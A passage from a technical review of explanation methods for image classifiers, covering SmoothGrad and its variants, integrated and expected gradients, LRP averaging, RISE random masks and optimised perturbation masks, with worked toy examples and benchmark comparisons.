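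More recent automated tests try to predict graded responses. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues caption each patch of an image and have a language model infer what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to. A language model then predicts the feature's activation for every patch of five strongly activating images and five random ones, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Existing measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another. The test works entirely through captions, so it can't compare kinds of picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares kinds of synthetic picture, but it measures plausibility, using ratings by four people and two AI models of how clearly each set conveys a shared meaning.

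### What this implies for averages

None of these studies scored an averaged image, such as the Neuron Feature of Rafegas and colleagues, so the 92% for photographs may not hold for their average. An average contains no information that isn't in the images behind it, so an ideal observer could never do better with the average than with the full set. People are not ideal observers, and they might do better or worse with the average.

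For the unit |x₁|, suppose the references are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the test images are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The references make it easy to choose between the test images, because (1, 0) matches a reference. The average of the references is (0, 0), which is equally far from both test images, so it doesn't help with the choice.

Averaging can also remove a feature that doesn't affect the unit's response. Suppose a unit returns x₁, the references are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the test images are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Someone who looks for the closest match to any one reference will choose (0, 2), which is at a distance of 1 from (1, 2), while (1, 0) is at a distance of 2 from both references. But the unit returns 0 for (0, 2) and 1 for (1, 0), so the correct choice is (1, 0), which is exactly the average of the references.

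The human results give some reason to expect averages to do worse when the examples vary. In the second experiment of Borowski and colleagues, accuracy with photographs rose from 73% with one exciting reference to 91% with nine exciting and nine unexciting ones. Some of that gain presumably came from seeing the feature in several forms, which an average would merge. However, a Neuron Feature can average 100 crops, far more than participants saw, all aligned on the neuron's receptive field. The experiments used whole channels and full photographs, where the feature may be anywhere, so averaging those photographs would blur it much more.

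The closest thing to a test of averages is the Machine Interpretability Score. DreamSim turns each image into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors as their similarity. If we scale every vector to length 1, the cosine is a dot product, and the average of nine dot products equals one dot product with the average vector. The expression in braces therefore simplifies to

(v⁺ − v⁻) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

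where v⁺ and v⁻ are the vectors of the two test photographs, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages for the two sets of references. The difference m⁺ − m⁻ has the same form as a classification image. The score's success suggests that an average can preserve much of what people use in this task, provided that it is taken over suitable features. It doesn't support averaging pixels. Moving a dog's face across an image changes most of the pixels it touches, but probably changes DreamSim's vector much less.

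A direct comparison would show one group a set of crops for a unit, another group the average of those crops, and a third a synthetic image for the same unit. Each group would then do both the occlusion task and a version of the photograph task with test images from across the unit's range. Leaving out the reference images that don't excite the unit would keep participants from answering by elimination. The occlusion task matters most for averages, because participants can do well on the photograph task by using the accompanying content that an average tends to keep.

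## Averaging gradients over noisy copies and along a path

An attribution map concerns a single image, and the simplest one is the gradient at that image, drawn as a heatmap. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, but the heatmap usually looks like scattered speckle. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which produces a much cleaner heatmap. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a line from a blank image to the real one.

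### Why a raw gradient map looks noisy

Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations for the speckle. The network might depend on pixels scattered across the image, in which case the map is faithful. Alternatively, the gradient might change so quickly between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them means little.

One experiment in support of the second explanation gradually moved a photograph towards a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. This is evidence that gradients can be unstable, although the experiment tested only one pixel in one photograph.

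The unit relu(x) is one source of instability because its gradient switches from 0 to 1 as x passes 0. A deep network contains many such units, and a tiny change to the image can switch the gradients of a lot of them. Newer networks often use smooth activation functions instead. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such networks, including the transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3. Their gradients don't jump, but they can still change a lot over a short distance.

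None of this makes the raw gradient wrong, but the changes it describes may be smaller than any that people care about.

### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred network

SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

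Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. For pixel values from 0 to 255, 10% noise has a standard deviation of 25.5, which is clearly visible. These settings are still common. For example, Bacha and George use 10% noise and 50 copies in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), partly to make their heatmaps more visually appealing.

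SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, not over neighbouring pixels. Suppose a linear unit has the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 along a row of pixels. Its gradient is the same for every image, so SmoothGrad returns the same alternating pattern however strong the noise is. Blurring the heatmap would mix neighbouring positive and negative values and cancel the pattern. Fine detail therefore survives SmoothGrad if it is consistent across the noisy copies.

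We can say exactly what the average estimates. Let f_σ be a blurred version of the network, whose output for an image x is the average output for noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

As the number of copies grows, SmoothGrad converges to the exact gradient of this blurred network.

For example, relu(x) has gradient 0 at x = −0.1. With σ = 0.1, a noisy copy of this input is positive only if the noise is more than one standard deviation above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. The gradient is then 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. The blurred unit has the same slope at this point, and its output is 0.008, where the original unit's is 0.

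This result requires signed gradients. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients, but found that displaying absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background would have positive ones. Sarpong and Commey's definition of SmoothGrad takes absolute values before averaging, and they point out that the average is then no longer the gradient of any blurred network.

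A unit that computes |x| shows the difference between averaging signed gradients and averaging their absolute values. Blurring rounds the V-shaped graph into a smooth curve with its minimum at 0. At x = 0, the positive and negative gradients cancel, so the signed average is 0, which is the correct slope of the blurred curve. The absolute values average to 1 at every x, which can't be the slope to the left of 0, where the curve descends.

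Taking absolute values before averaging also prevents random fluctuations from cancelling. If a pixel's gradient varies around 0 like Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the signed average tends to 0, but the average absolute value tends to about 0.8s. Researchers should state which order they use, because the two maps can differ greatly.

### An error or an answer to a different question

Whether 0.16 is the right answer for relu(x) at x = −0.1 depends on which change to x we mean. For a tiny change, the answer is 0. Raising x by 0.2 raises the output from 0 to 0.1, an average slope of 0.5. Deleting x by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 0, which suggests x contributed nothing.

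The value 0.16 describes the response to random noise of a particular size. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad converges to the same map as a version of LIME that generates noisy copies of an image, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear model to those outputs by least squares. The proof uses the same Gaussian identity as the spike-triggered average. For relu(x), the straight line that best fits the outputs for the noisy copies has a slope of 0.16.

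SmoothGrad correctly measures average sensitivity to noise, but it is wrong to read its map as the gradient of the original network or as the effect of deleting a pixel. People who look at heatmaps rarely want to know about sensitivity to noise. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether the lesion affected the diagnosis, not how the score would respond to noise in the scan.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with other methods that improve visual quality by explaining a smoother surrogate for the network. Averaging the network's class scores over the same noisy copies would be a quick check on this surrogate. If the surrogate fails to recognise a gazelle that the original network recognised, its gradient is poor evidence of how the original network did so.

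Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps for 200 random images and found that SmoothGrad's were consistently more coherent than those from raw or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not the background. This inspection tested plausibility rather than faithfulness. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth and that the improvement might have causes other than the removal of meaningless fluctuations.

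Blurring makes the maps more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the gradient's length never exceeds G, then SmoothGrad with unlimited copies changes by at most G/(2σ) for each unit of distance between two images. For relu(x) with σ = 0.1, this limit is 5, and SmoothGrad's fastest actual change is about 4 per unit, while the raw gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Stability is useful because indistinguishable images should not usually need different explanations. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map that is blank for every image is also perfectly stable.

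### Means, squares and variances

Some researchers replace the mean gradient with the mean of the squared gradients (SmoothGrad-Squared) or the variance of the gradients (VarGrad). The table shows the value each gives for one pixel and two noisy copies.

| Gradients at the two copies | SmoothGrad | Mean absolute value | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
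| +1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +3 and +1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) expresses VarGrad as the mean of the squared gradients minus the square of the mean gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. Squaring prevents cancellation, so a pixel with gradients of +1 and −1 no longer looks irrelevant. However, that pixel gets the same score as one with a steady gradient of +1, even though only the steady pixel reliably raises the output when increased.

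Squaring also adds contrast, because a gradient three times as large gets nine times the score. This makes the map look more concentrated without changing the ranking of the pixels. Benchmarks such as ROAR remove pixels in order of their score, so the added variance would affect their results but the added contrast would not.

VarGrad measures something quite different from the gradient. The unit 5x₁ depends entirely on x₁, but its gradient is always 5, so its VarGrad is 0. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports a theoretical result that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. For weak noise, a short calculation gives

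VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

The unit x₁x₂ has a VarGrad of σ² for both pixels at every image, even at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. VarGrad thus shows where the network's response is curved or where pixels interact. The unit 5x₁ has a VarGrad of zero, but its blurred version has a gradient of 5 with respect to x₁, so VarGrad can't be another estimate of the blurred network's gradient, which is how Sarpong and Commey describe it.

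### How much noise and how many copies

More copies reduce only the random error. Suppose a pixel's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across copies. The error in the average is about 5/√n, which is 1 for 25 copies, 0.7 for 50 and 0.5 for 100. Halving the error requires four times as many copies, which may be why the maps change little after 50. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of copies needed for a given overall error grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels. In practice, they found that far fewer copies were enough than their theory requires.

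The noise level matters more, because it determines which blurred network the map describes. Smilkov and colleagues chose 10–20% noise by eye and note that the ideal level depends on the image. Their evidence for unstable gradients came from changes too small to see, so it doesn't justify blurring with this much noise. Weaker noise would keep the blurred network closer to the original but leave more speckle in the map.

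*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which concerns weather forecasting, summarises other objections: noisy copies are out of distribution, and the maps can change drastically with the noise level. It also objects that existing theory treats noise as changing only the strength of the attribution at each location. If a highlighted edge moves from copy to copy, averaging will blur it.

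Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range. They call this share SmoothGrad's "inherent noise", but it describes the inputs and does not measure how much of the finished map is noise. The share also depends on brightness, ranging from about 1% for a pixel in the middle of the range to 50% for a pure black or white pixel.

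Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets a separate noise level, σ, for each pixel. At the recommended setting, σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, divided by 2.24. A mid-grey pixel gets noise of about 22% of the range, and a pure black or white pixel gets none. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the average noise level is 11%, compared with 20% for SmoothGrad. AdaptGrad's maps might look more detailed simply because it adds less noise. Comparing it with SmoothGrad at 11% would help settle this.

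Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrates on a few pixels. On VGG16, the raw gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561, and the methods ranked in the same order on two other networks. The researchers acknowledge that such measures evaluate explanations only indirectly. A concentrated map is easier to read, but it can highlight the wrong pixels. Keeping pixel values in range also doesn't make the noisy copies natural, since a photograph covered in speckle is still unlike most training images.

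*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) smooths gradients without sampling by using a formula to soften the network's on-off switches. For relu(x) at x = −0.1, replacing the gradient of 0 with 0.16 would give the same result as SmoothGrad in one pass. In a deep network, the noise that reaches each switch depends on the earlier layers, so softening each switch separately may not match SmoothGrad.

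### Averaging over weights and averaging relevance maps

NoiseGrad adds noise to the network rather than the image. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the gradient, and averages over many such altered networks. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that all three methods estimate the gradient of a blurred function but blur it over different variables.

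For example, the unit relu(w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) with both weights equal to 1 returns 0 at the image (1, 1.1), where its gradient is (0, 0). SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about (0.24, −0.24), and NoiseGrad with 10% noise in the weights gives about (0.27, −0.23). The results are similar, but NoiseGrad averages over networks that nobody trained. This could help show whether an explanation depends on the exact weights, but it describes the network in use less directly.

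Researchers also average maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The simplest version in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) counts only positive contributions, and the shares add up to at most 1.

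Binder and colleagues prove that the error of an average over m copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for both LRP and gradients. The constant of proportionality depends on the size of the network's weights for gradients but not for this version of LRP, because its values lie between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are. They connect this to LRP's low sensitivity to randomising the weights, which is less desirable in a method meant to explain a trained network.

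The guarantee is very loose for individual pixels. With 50 copies, it ensures only that a pixel's average is within 0.19 of its true value with 95% probability. But if shares totalling 1 are spread over the 150,528 values of a colour image, the typical share is below 0.00001.

Binder and colleagues also measured convergence on three networks and 1,000 images by computing two separate averages for each image and measuring the distance between them. The distance was between 69 and 78,000 times as large for squared gradients as for the versions of LRP covered by their main theorem. Most of this gap came from the difference in scale, and the ratio fell to between 0.9 and 5.1 after they rescaled every average to the same length. LRP still usually converged faster, but a map can converge quickly to an unfaithful average.

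### Averaging along a path

Adding noise doesn't help much with saturation, where a feature has already raised the output as far as it can. For example, the unit min(x, 1) returns 1 at x = 2. Its gradient there is 0, even though x is the only reason the output isn't 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 also gives practically 0, because a noisy copy would have to fall ten standard deviations below 2 to reach the sloped part of the graph.

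Integrated gradients looks further away. It starts from a baseline image x′, often black, and averages the gradient along the straight line to the real image x. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output.

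This agreement follows from a general property called completeness, which means that the pixel attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate along the path gives both the total change in the output and the sum of the attributions. SmoothGrad maps do not generally have this property.

In practice, programs replace the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points, and completeness helps detect numerical errors. For min(x, 1) at x = 100, only the first 1% of the path has a nonzero gradient. Twenty evenly spaced points at 2.5, 7.5 and so on would all miss it and give an attribution of 0. The output changes by 1, so the discrepancy shows that the path needs more points.

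The same example shows how the map can depend on images that look little like the one it explains. If a network becomes confident early in the path, the attributions come mostly from very dark copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey warn that the early part of a path from a black image can lie outside the training distribution, where training does little to constrain the gradients.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not each pixel's share. For the unit x₁x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each pixel ½. If we raise x₁ first and then x₂, the result is (0, 1), because raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Raising x₂ first gives (1, 0). All three attributions add up to 1. The straight path treats the two pixels alike when the unit does, which is a reason to consider it fair but doesn't show that the network works that way.

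Other methods use different paths. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, and guided integrated gradients adapts the path to the gradients along it. Both still satisfy completeness, but their maps can differ from the straight-line map for the same network and photograph.

### Averaging over several starting images

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) means that a pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets an attribution of 0. For example, a unit that detects darkness by computing 1 − x, where 0 is black and 1 is white, outputs its highest value, 1, at a black pixel. A black baseline gives that pixel an attribution of 0, because neither the pixel nor the output changes along the path. A white baseline gives it (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. If a classifier recognises crows by their black feathers, its map with a black baseline would therefore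 leave out the blackest feathers.

The choice of baseline also affects how the map looks. In Zhou and colleagues' AdaptGrad experiments, switching from a black to a white baseline raised the concentration score on InceptionV3 from 0.635 to 0.708. Neither kind of noise smoothing changed the score by as much with either baseline.

Expected gradients avoids choosing a single baseline by drawing many from the training images:

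EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The average is over random training images x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. For the darkness unit at a black pixel, averaging over equal numbers of black and white baselines gives an attribution of ½. The attributions now add up to the output for this image minus the average output for the baselines. In this example, that difference is 1 − ½ = ½.

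Averaging over baselines is a natural way to find what distinguishes an image from typical ones, but it can again hide a pixel that matters. Suppose a unit returns the pixel's value, which is 0.5. The attribution is 0.5 with a black baseline and −0.5 with a white one, so the average is 0, even though changing the pixel would change the output by the same amount. The zero is correct only as a comparison with the average brightness of the baselines.

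Using real photographs as baselines doesn't keep the path within the training distribution either. The midpoint between a photograph of a dog and one of a truck shows both superimposed, and the network may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how it recognises dogs.

### Smoothing the map or training a smoother network

These methods all leave the network unchanged. Another option is to train a network to have smoother gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also produced cleaner maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest ones.

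Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error and trains the network to resist it. They also tried blurring the output channels of the network's first block and adding the result back to the original channels. They showed that, in a one-layer model, the gradient changes less between nearby images when the activation function is less curved, which explains why a smoother network should have more stable maps.

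The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ROAD benchmark removes pixels in order of their score and measures the effect. Higher values are meant to indicate greater faithfulness.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurred channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
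| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ROAD, raw gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD, raw gradient, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ROAD, integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ROAD, integrated gradients, ImageNette | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The smoother networks usually score higher on ROAD, but switching from raw to integrated gradients makes a much bigger difference than retraining. Scores are also hard to compare between networks, because a higher score could mean that the map is more faithful or that the retrained network is more sensitive to missing pixels. Bhusal and colleagues concentrate on raw and integrated gradients, so we can't tell from their results whether retraining works better than applying SmoothGrad to an ordinary network.

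SmoothGrad and training a smoother network also suit different purposes. Retraining doesn't help someone explain decisions an existing network has already made, because the new map would describe a different network. SmoothGrad has a similar problem, since it describes the blurred network, but that network is at least derived from the original. For a system still under development, developers can train a smoother network, whose raw gradient describes the model people will actually use. SmoothGrad's map would also describe the model in use if developers made predictions with the blurred network, by averaging the original network's scores over noisy copies of each image.

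The loss of accuracy is large, however, and cleaner maps may hide it from users. Bhusal and colleagues showed raw-gradient maps for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the classifications averaged 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for the adversarially trained networks with blurred channels. The networks they trusted more were about 10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

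## Averaging random masks, and optimising a single mask instead

Gradients predict how the score would respond if pixels changed. A more direct test is to hide part of the image, run the network again and see whether the score drops. Hiding one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, because the other copy stays visible. RISE therefore hides many random regions at once and averages the results over thousands of masks. The meaningful perturbation and extremal perturbation methods instead search for one small mask that has a large effect on the score.

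### How RISE builds its map

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make each mask from a 7 × 7 grid, setting every cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability. They enlarge the grid by interpolation to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset, so that the cell edges are soft and fall in different places each time. They then multiply the image by the mask, which turns hidden regions black, and record the network's probability for the class. The value of the map at pixel u is

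RISE(u) = Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(u) / (N · E[M(u)])

where x ⊙ Mᵢ is the image multiplied by the i-th mask, f is the class probability and N is the number of masks.

A mask that hides u has Mᵢ(u) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Only masks that show u count, and N · E[M(u)] is the expected number of those. The map therefore estimates the mean score given that u is visible. (Interpolated masks also contain values between 0 and 1, so in practice this is a weighted mean.)

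The masks are coarse because masking every pixel independently can cause erratic changes in the score and would allow 2^50,176 different masks for a 224 × 224 image, compared with 2^49 for the grid before shifting. Coarse masks reduce resolution, since each cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels.

RISE needs only the network's outputs, and one set of masked images gives a map for every class. For one photograph of sheep, a ResNet50 also predicted "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

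### What the average gives three patches

Suppose an image has three patches, each visible with probability ½, so all eight masks are equally likely. If the network needs patches 1 and 2 together, the score is 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. Patch 1 is visible in four masks, two of which also show patch 2, so its value is 0.5. Patch 2 also gets 0.5. Patch 3 is visible in four masks, only one of which shows both of the others, so it gets 0.25.

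Now suppose that either patch 1 or patch 2 is enough. Every mask that shows either patch scores 1, so both patches get 1. Three of the four masks that show patch 3 also show patch 1 or patch 2, so patch 3 gets 0.75.

Patch 3 has no effect in either case, but its value is never 0. To see why, let K be the mean score when a certain patch is visible, R the mean score when it is hidden, and p the probability that it is visible. The mean over all masks is pK + (1 − p)R, so

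K − overall mean = (1 − p)(K − R)

For an irrelevant patch, K equals R, and its value in the map is the overall mean score, which is 0 only if every masked image scores 0. A relevant patch's value differs from this mean by (1 − p) times its average effect, K − R. With p = ½, the difference is half the average effect. Patch 1 has K = 0.5 and R = 0 in the first case and K = 1 and R = 0.5 in the second, so in both cases its average effect is 0.5 and its contrast with patch 3 is 0.25.

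Raw values therefore don't mean the same thing in different images, since 0.5 marks a necessary patch in the first case and 0.75 marks an irrelevant one in the second. Programs also often stretch the map to fill the colour scale, which turns both maps into (1, 1, 0). The viewer then can't tell whether the network needs both patches or just one of them.

Changing p would help to distinguish the two cases. With p = 0.1, the contrast falls to 0.09 if both patches are necessary and rises to 0.81 if either is enough. With p = 0.9, the contrasts are 0.09 and 0.01, respectively. Masks that hide less keep the image closer to a normal photograph, but they leave almost no contrast for patches that contain duplicated evidence.

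Opposite effects can also cancel, as they do with gradients. If the score is 1 when exactly one of patches 1 and 2 is visible and 0 otherwise, all three patches get 0.5 and the map is uniform.

### When the scores hardly vary

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, found that RISE sometimes gives almost the same map whatever the image. This typically happens when the object nearly fills the picture, so that the network recognises it under any mask. The scores are then nearly equal, so the weighted average of the masks is close to their plain average. A finite set of random masks covers some places more often than others, and the map shows this accidental pattern. Qiu and colleagues counted a map as degraded if its correlation with the average mask exceeded 0.8, which was true of 7.4% of cases.

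If the score is the same for all N masks, the map's values still vary between pixels by about 1/√N of the score, or 1.6% for the 4,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used with VGG16. If any one of seven patches is enough for recognition, each patch's value differs from the background by only 1/2⁷, or 0.8%. This difference is half the size of the noise, and stretching the colours amplifies both.

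Some of this noise could be avoided by dividing each pixel's sum by the total weight it actually received instead of the expected weight, which would make the map exactly flat when the scores are constant. Subtracting the mean score before averaging would do the same. The formula that Qiu and colleagues give for RISE has no division. A flat map would be of little use for finding the important region, but it would correctly show that no single region made a noticeable difference.

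Degraded maps can still do well on plausibility tests. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, the highest point of a degraded map fell inside the object's bounding box 79% of the time, presumably because the objects were large.

Qiu and colleagues' remedy, RISE+, multiplies each score by an estimate of how much the masked image resembles the training data. A separately trained network produces this estimate, which ranges from 0 for a fully grey image to 1 for the original. In degraded cases, this raised the share of hits from 79% to 95%. But if the classifier's score is constant, all the variation in the new map must come from the second network. The map may then highlight the object without revealing anything about the classifier.

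Other evidence for RISE+ has a similar weakness. Participants in a 39-person study preferred its maps, which shows that the maps are more plausible. On VOC photographs, RISE+ did worse than RISE on the usual deletion benchmark and better only on a version that uses the same resemblance estimate.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE is slow and that its maps can be noisy, especially when objects vary in size. Some of their examples show highlights scattered over the background. With ResNet50, they used 8,000 masks per image, whereas a plain gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass.

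### Optimising one mask with penalties

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use gradients to search for a good mask instead of sampling masks at random. Their deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse:

m* = argmin [f(x masked by m) + λ₁ Σ(1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ|∇m(u)|^β]

Here m(u) is 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where the method removes it, usually by blurring. The first penalty limits the area removed and the second makes the mask smooth. In a preservation game, the method looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high.

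The smoothness penalty matters for the same reason as in activation maximisation. With weaker safeguards, the optimiser finds masks that disrupt the network without removing the object. One such mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp shapes in the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimise a 28 × 28 mask, enlarge and blur it, and shift it slightly at random during the 300 optimisation steps. RISE needs less of this protection because its masks are generated at random rather than chosen for their effect on the network.

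An optimised mask can be tested by editing the image. For a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They also simplified their masks and applied them to 5,000 images, replacing the masked regions with blur, noise or a constant colour. The scores fell quickly with all three, although the optimiser had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks don't depend on a peculiarity of the blur, but it doesn't establish that they are the smallest possible.

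However, the penalties on area and roughness can hide real causes. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that very small objects produced no clear highlights, and they attribute this to the penalties.

The strength of the penalty can also change the map, even for the same network. Suppose the score is 1 if either of two patches is visible and 0 if both are hidden, and the best mask minimises the score plus a penalty of λ per hidden patch. With λ = 0.1, hiding both patches gives a total of 0.2, compared with 1 for hiding nothing, so the best mask hides both. With λ = 0.6, hiding both gives 1.2, so the best mask hides nothing and the map is empty.

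### Fixing the area instead

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this trade-off by choosing the area in advance. For each of several areas, they look for the mask that keeps the score highest while showing exactly that share of the image. They report the smallest area whose mask achieves a target score, usually that of the unmasked image.

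The method enforces the area by sorting the mask's values and comparing them with a list that has the right number of zeros and ones. For a four-pixel mask of (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) and an area of one half, the sorted values are (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.22. A very large weight on this penalty pushes the mask towards the right area and towards values of 0 and 1. Building the mask from soft-edged discs makes it smooth.

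In principle, the result means that no smaller mask reaches the target. In practice, this holds only among smooth masks, for the areas tested, and if the optimiser has found the best mask of each size. The standard settings test six areas between 5% and 80%, with 1,600 steps for each. That makes 9,600 forward and backward passes per image, so extremal perturbations take at least as much computation as RISE.

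Fong and colleagues found that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, showing more of the image, up to the chosen area, never lowered the score. But for a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. The mask alone doesn't show whether the rest of the photograph counted against "porcupine" or the partly blurred image affected the network in some unusual way.

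### The same three patches under each method

| Method | Patches 1 and 2 needed together | Either patch 1 or patch 2 enough |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75 |
| Smallest region that keeps the score | patches 1 and 2 | patch 1 or patch 2, but not both |
| Smallest region whose removal destroys the score | patch 1 or patch 2, but not both | patches 1 and 2 |
| Hybrid of the two | patches 1 and 2 | patches 1 and 2 |

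An optimised mask leaves out patch 3 entirely, which RISE can't do. But each game drops a real cause in one of the two cases, and the starting mask or small numerical differences decide which patch remains. If a photograph shows two dogs and one is enough for the label, a preservation mask may show only one of them. That doesn't mean the network ignored the other.

The hybrid game, which Fong and colleagues also consider, maximises the score of the visible part minus the score of the hidden part. Its mask covers both causes in both cases, so, like a rescaled RISE map, it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Running the preservation and deletion games separately does, because the preservation mask is larger in the first case and the deletion mask is larger in the second. A published map from only one game omits the other mask needed for this comparison.

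### Measured comparisons

Fong and colleagues compared RISE and extremal perturbations in the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the object. The table gives the percentage of hits.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
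| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |

Extremal perturbations lead RISE by 0.7 to 2.5 points. On the more difficult VOC images with ResNet50, they are practically tied (78.7 against 78.8). Fong and Vedaldi's older method scored 37.5% in its own pointing test on COCO, lower than the 45.4% achieved by simply sliding a blurred disc over the image.

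These results don't show that optimising is better than averaging. A mask of zeros and ones has no highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four areas and blurred the sum before the test, which means the winning map was also an average. The two methods also remove pixels differently. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what behaviour they explain and how they summarise the effect. RISE replaces pixels with zeros and reports the mean score when a feature is included, while extremal perturbations blur pixels and report a subset with a high score. The small lead could come from either difference.

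Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME and a sliding grey square, but not with an optimised mask. They used the deletion and insertion benchmarks, which remove or restore pixels in the order given by the attribution map. RISE had the best scores on both networks. On ResNet50, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM.

### Learning to produce the map

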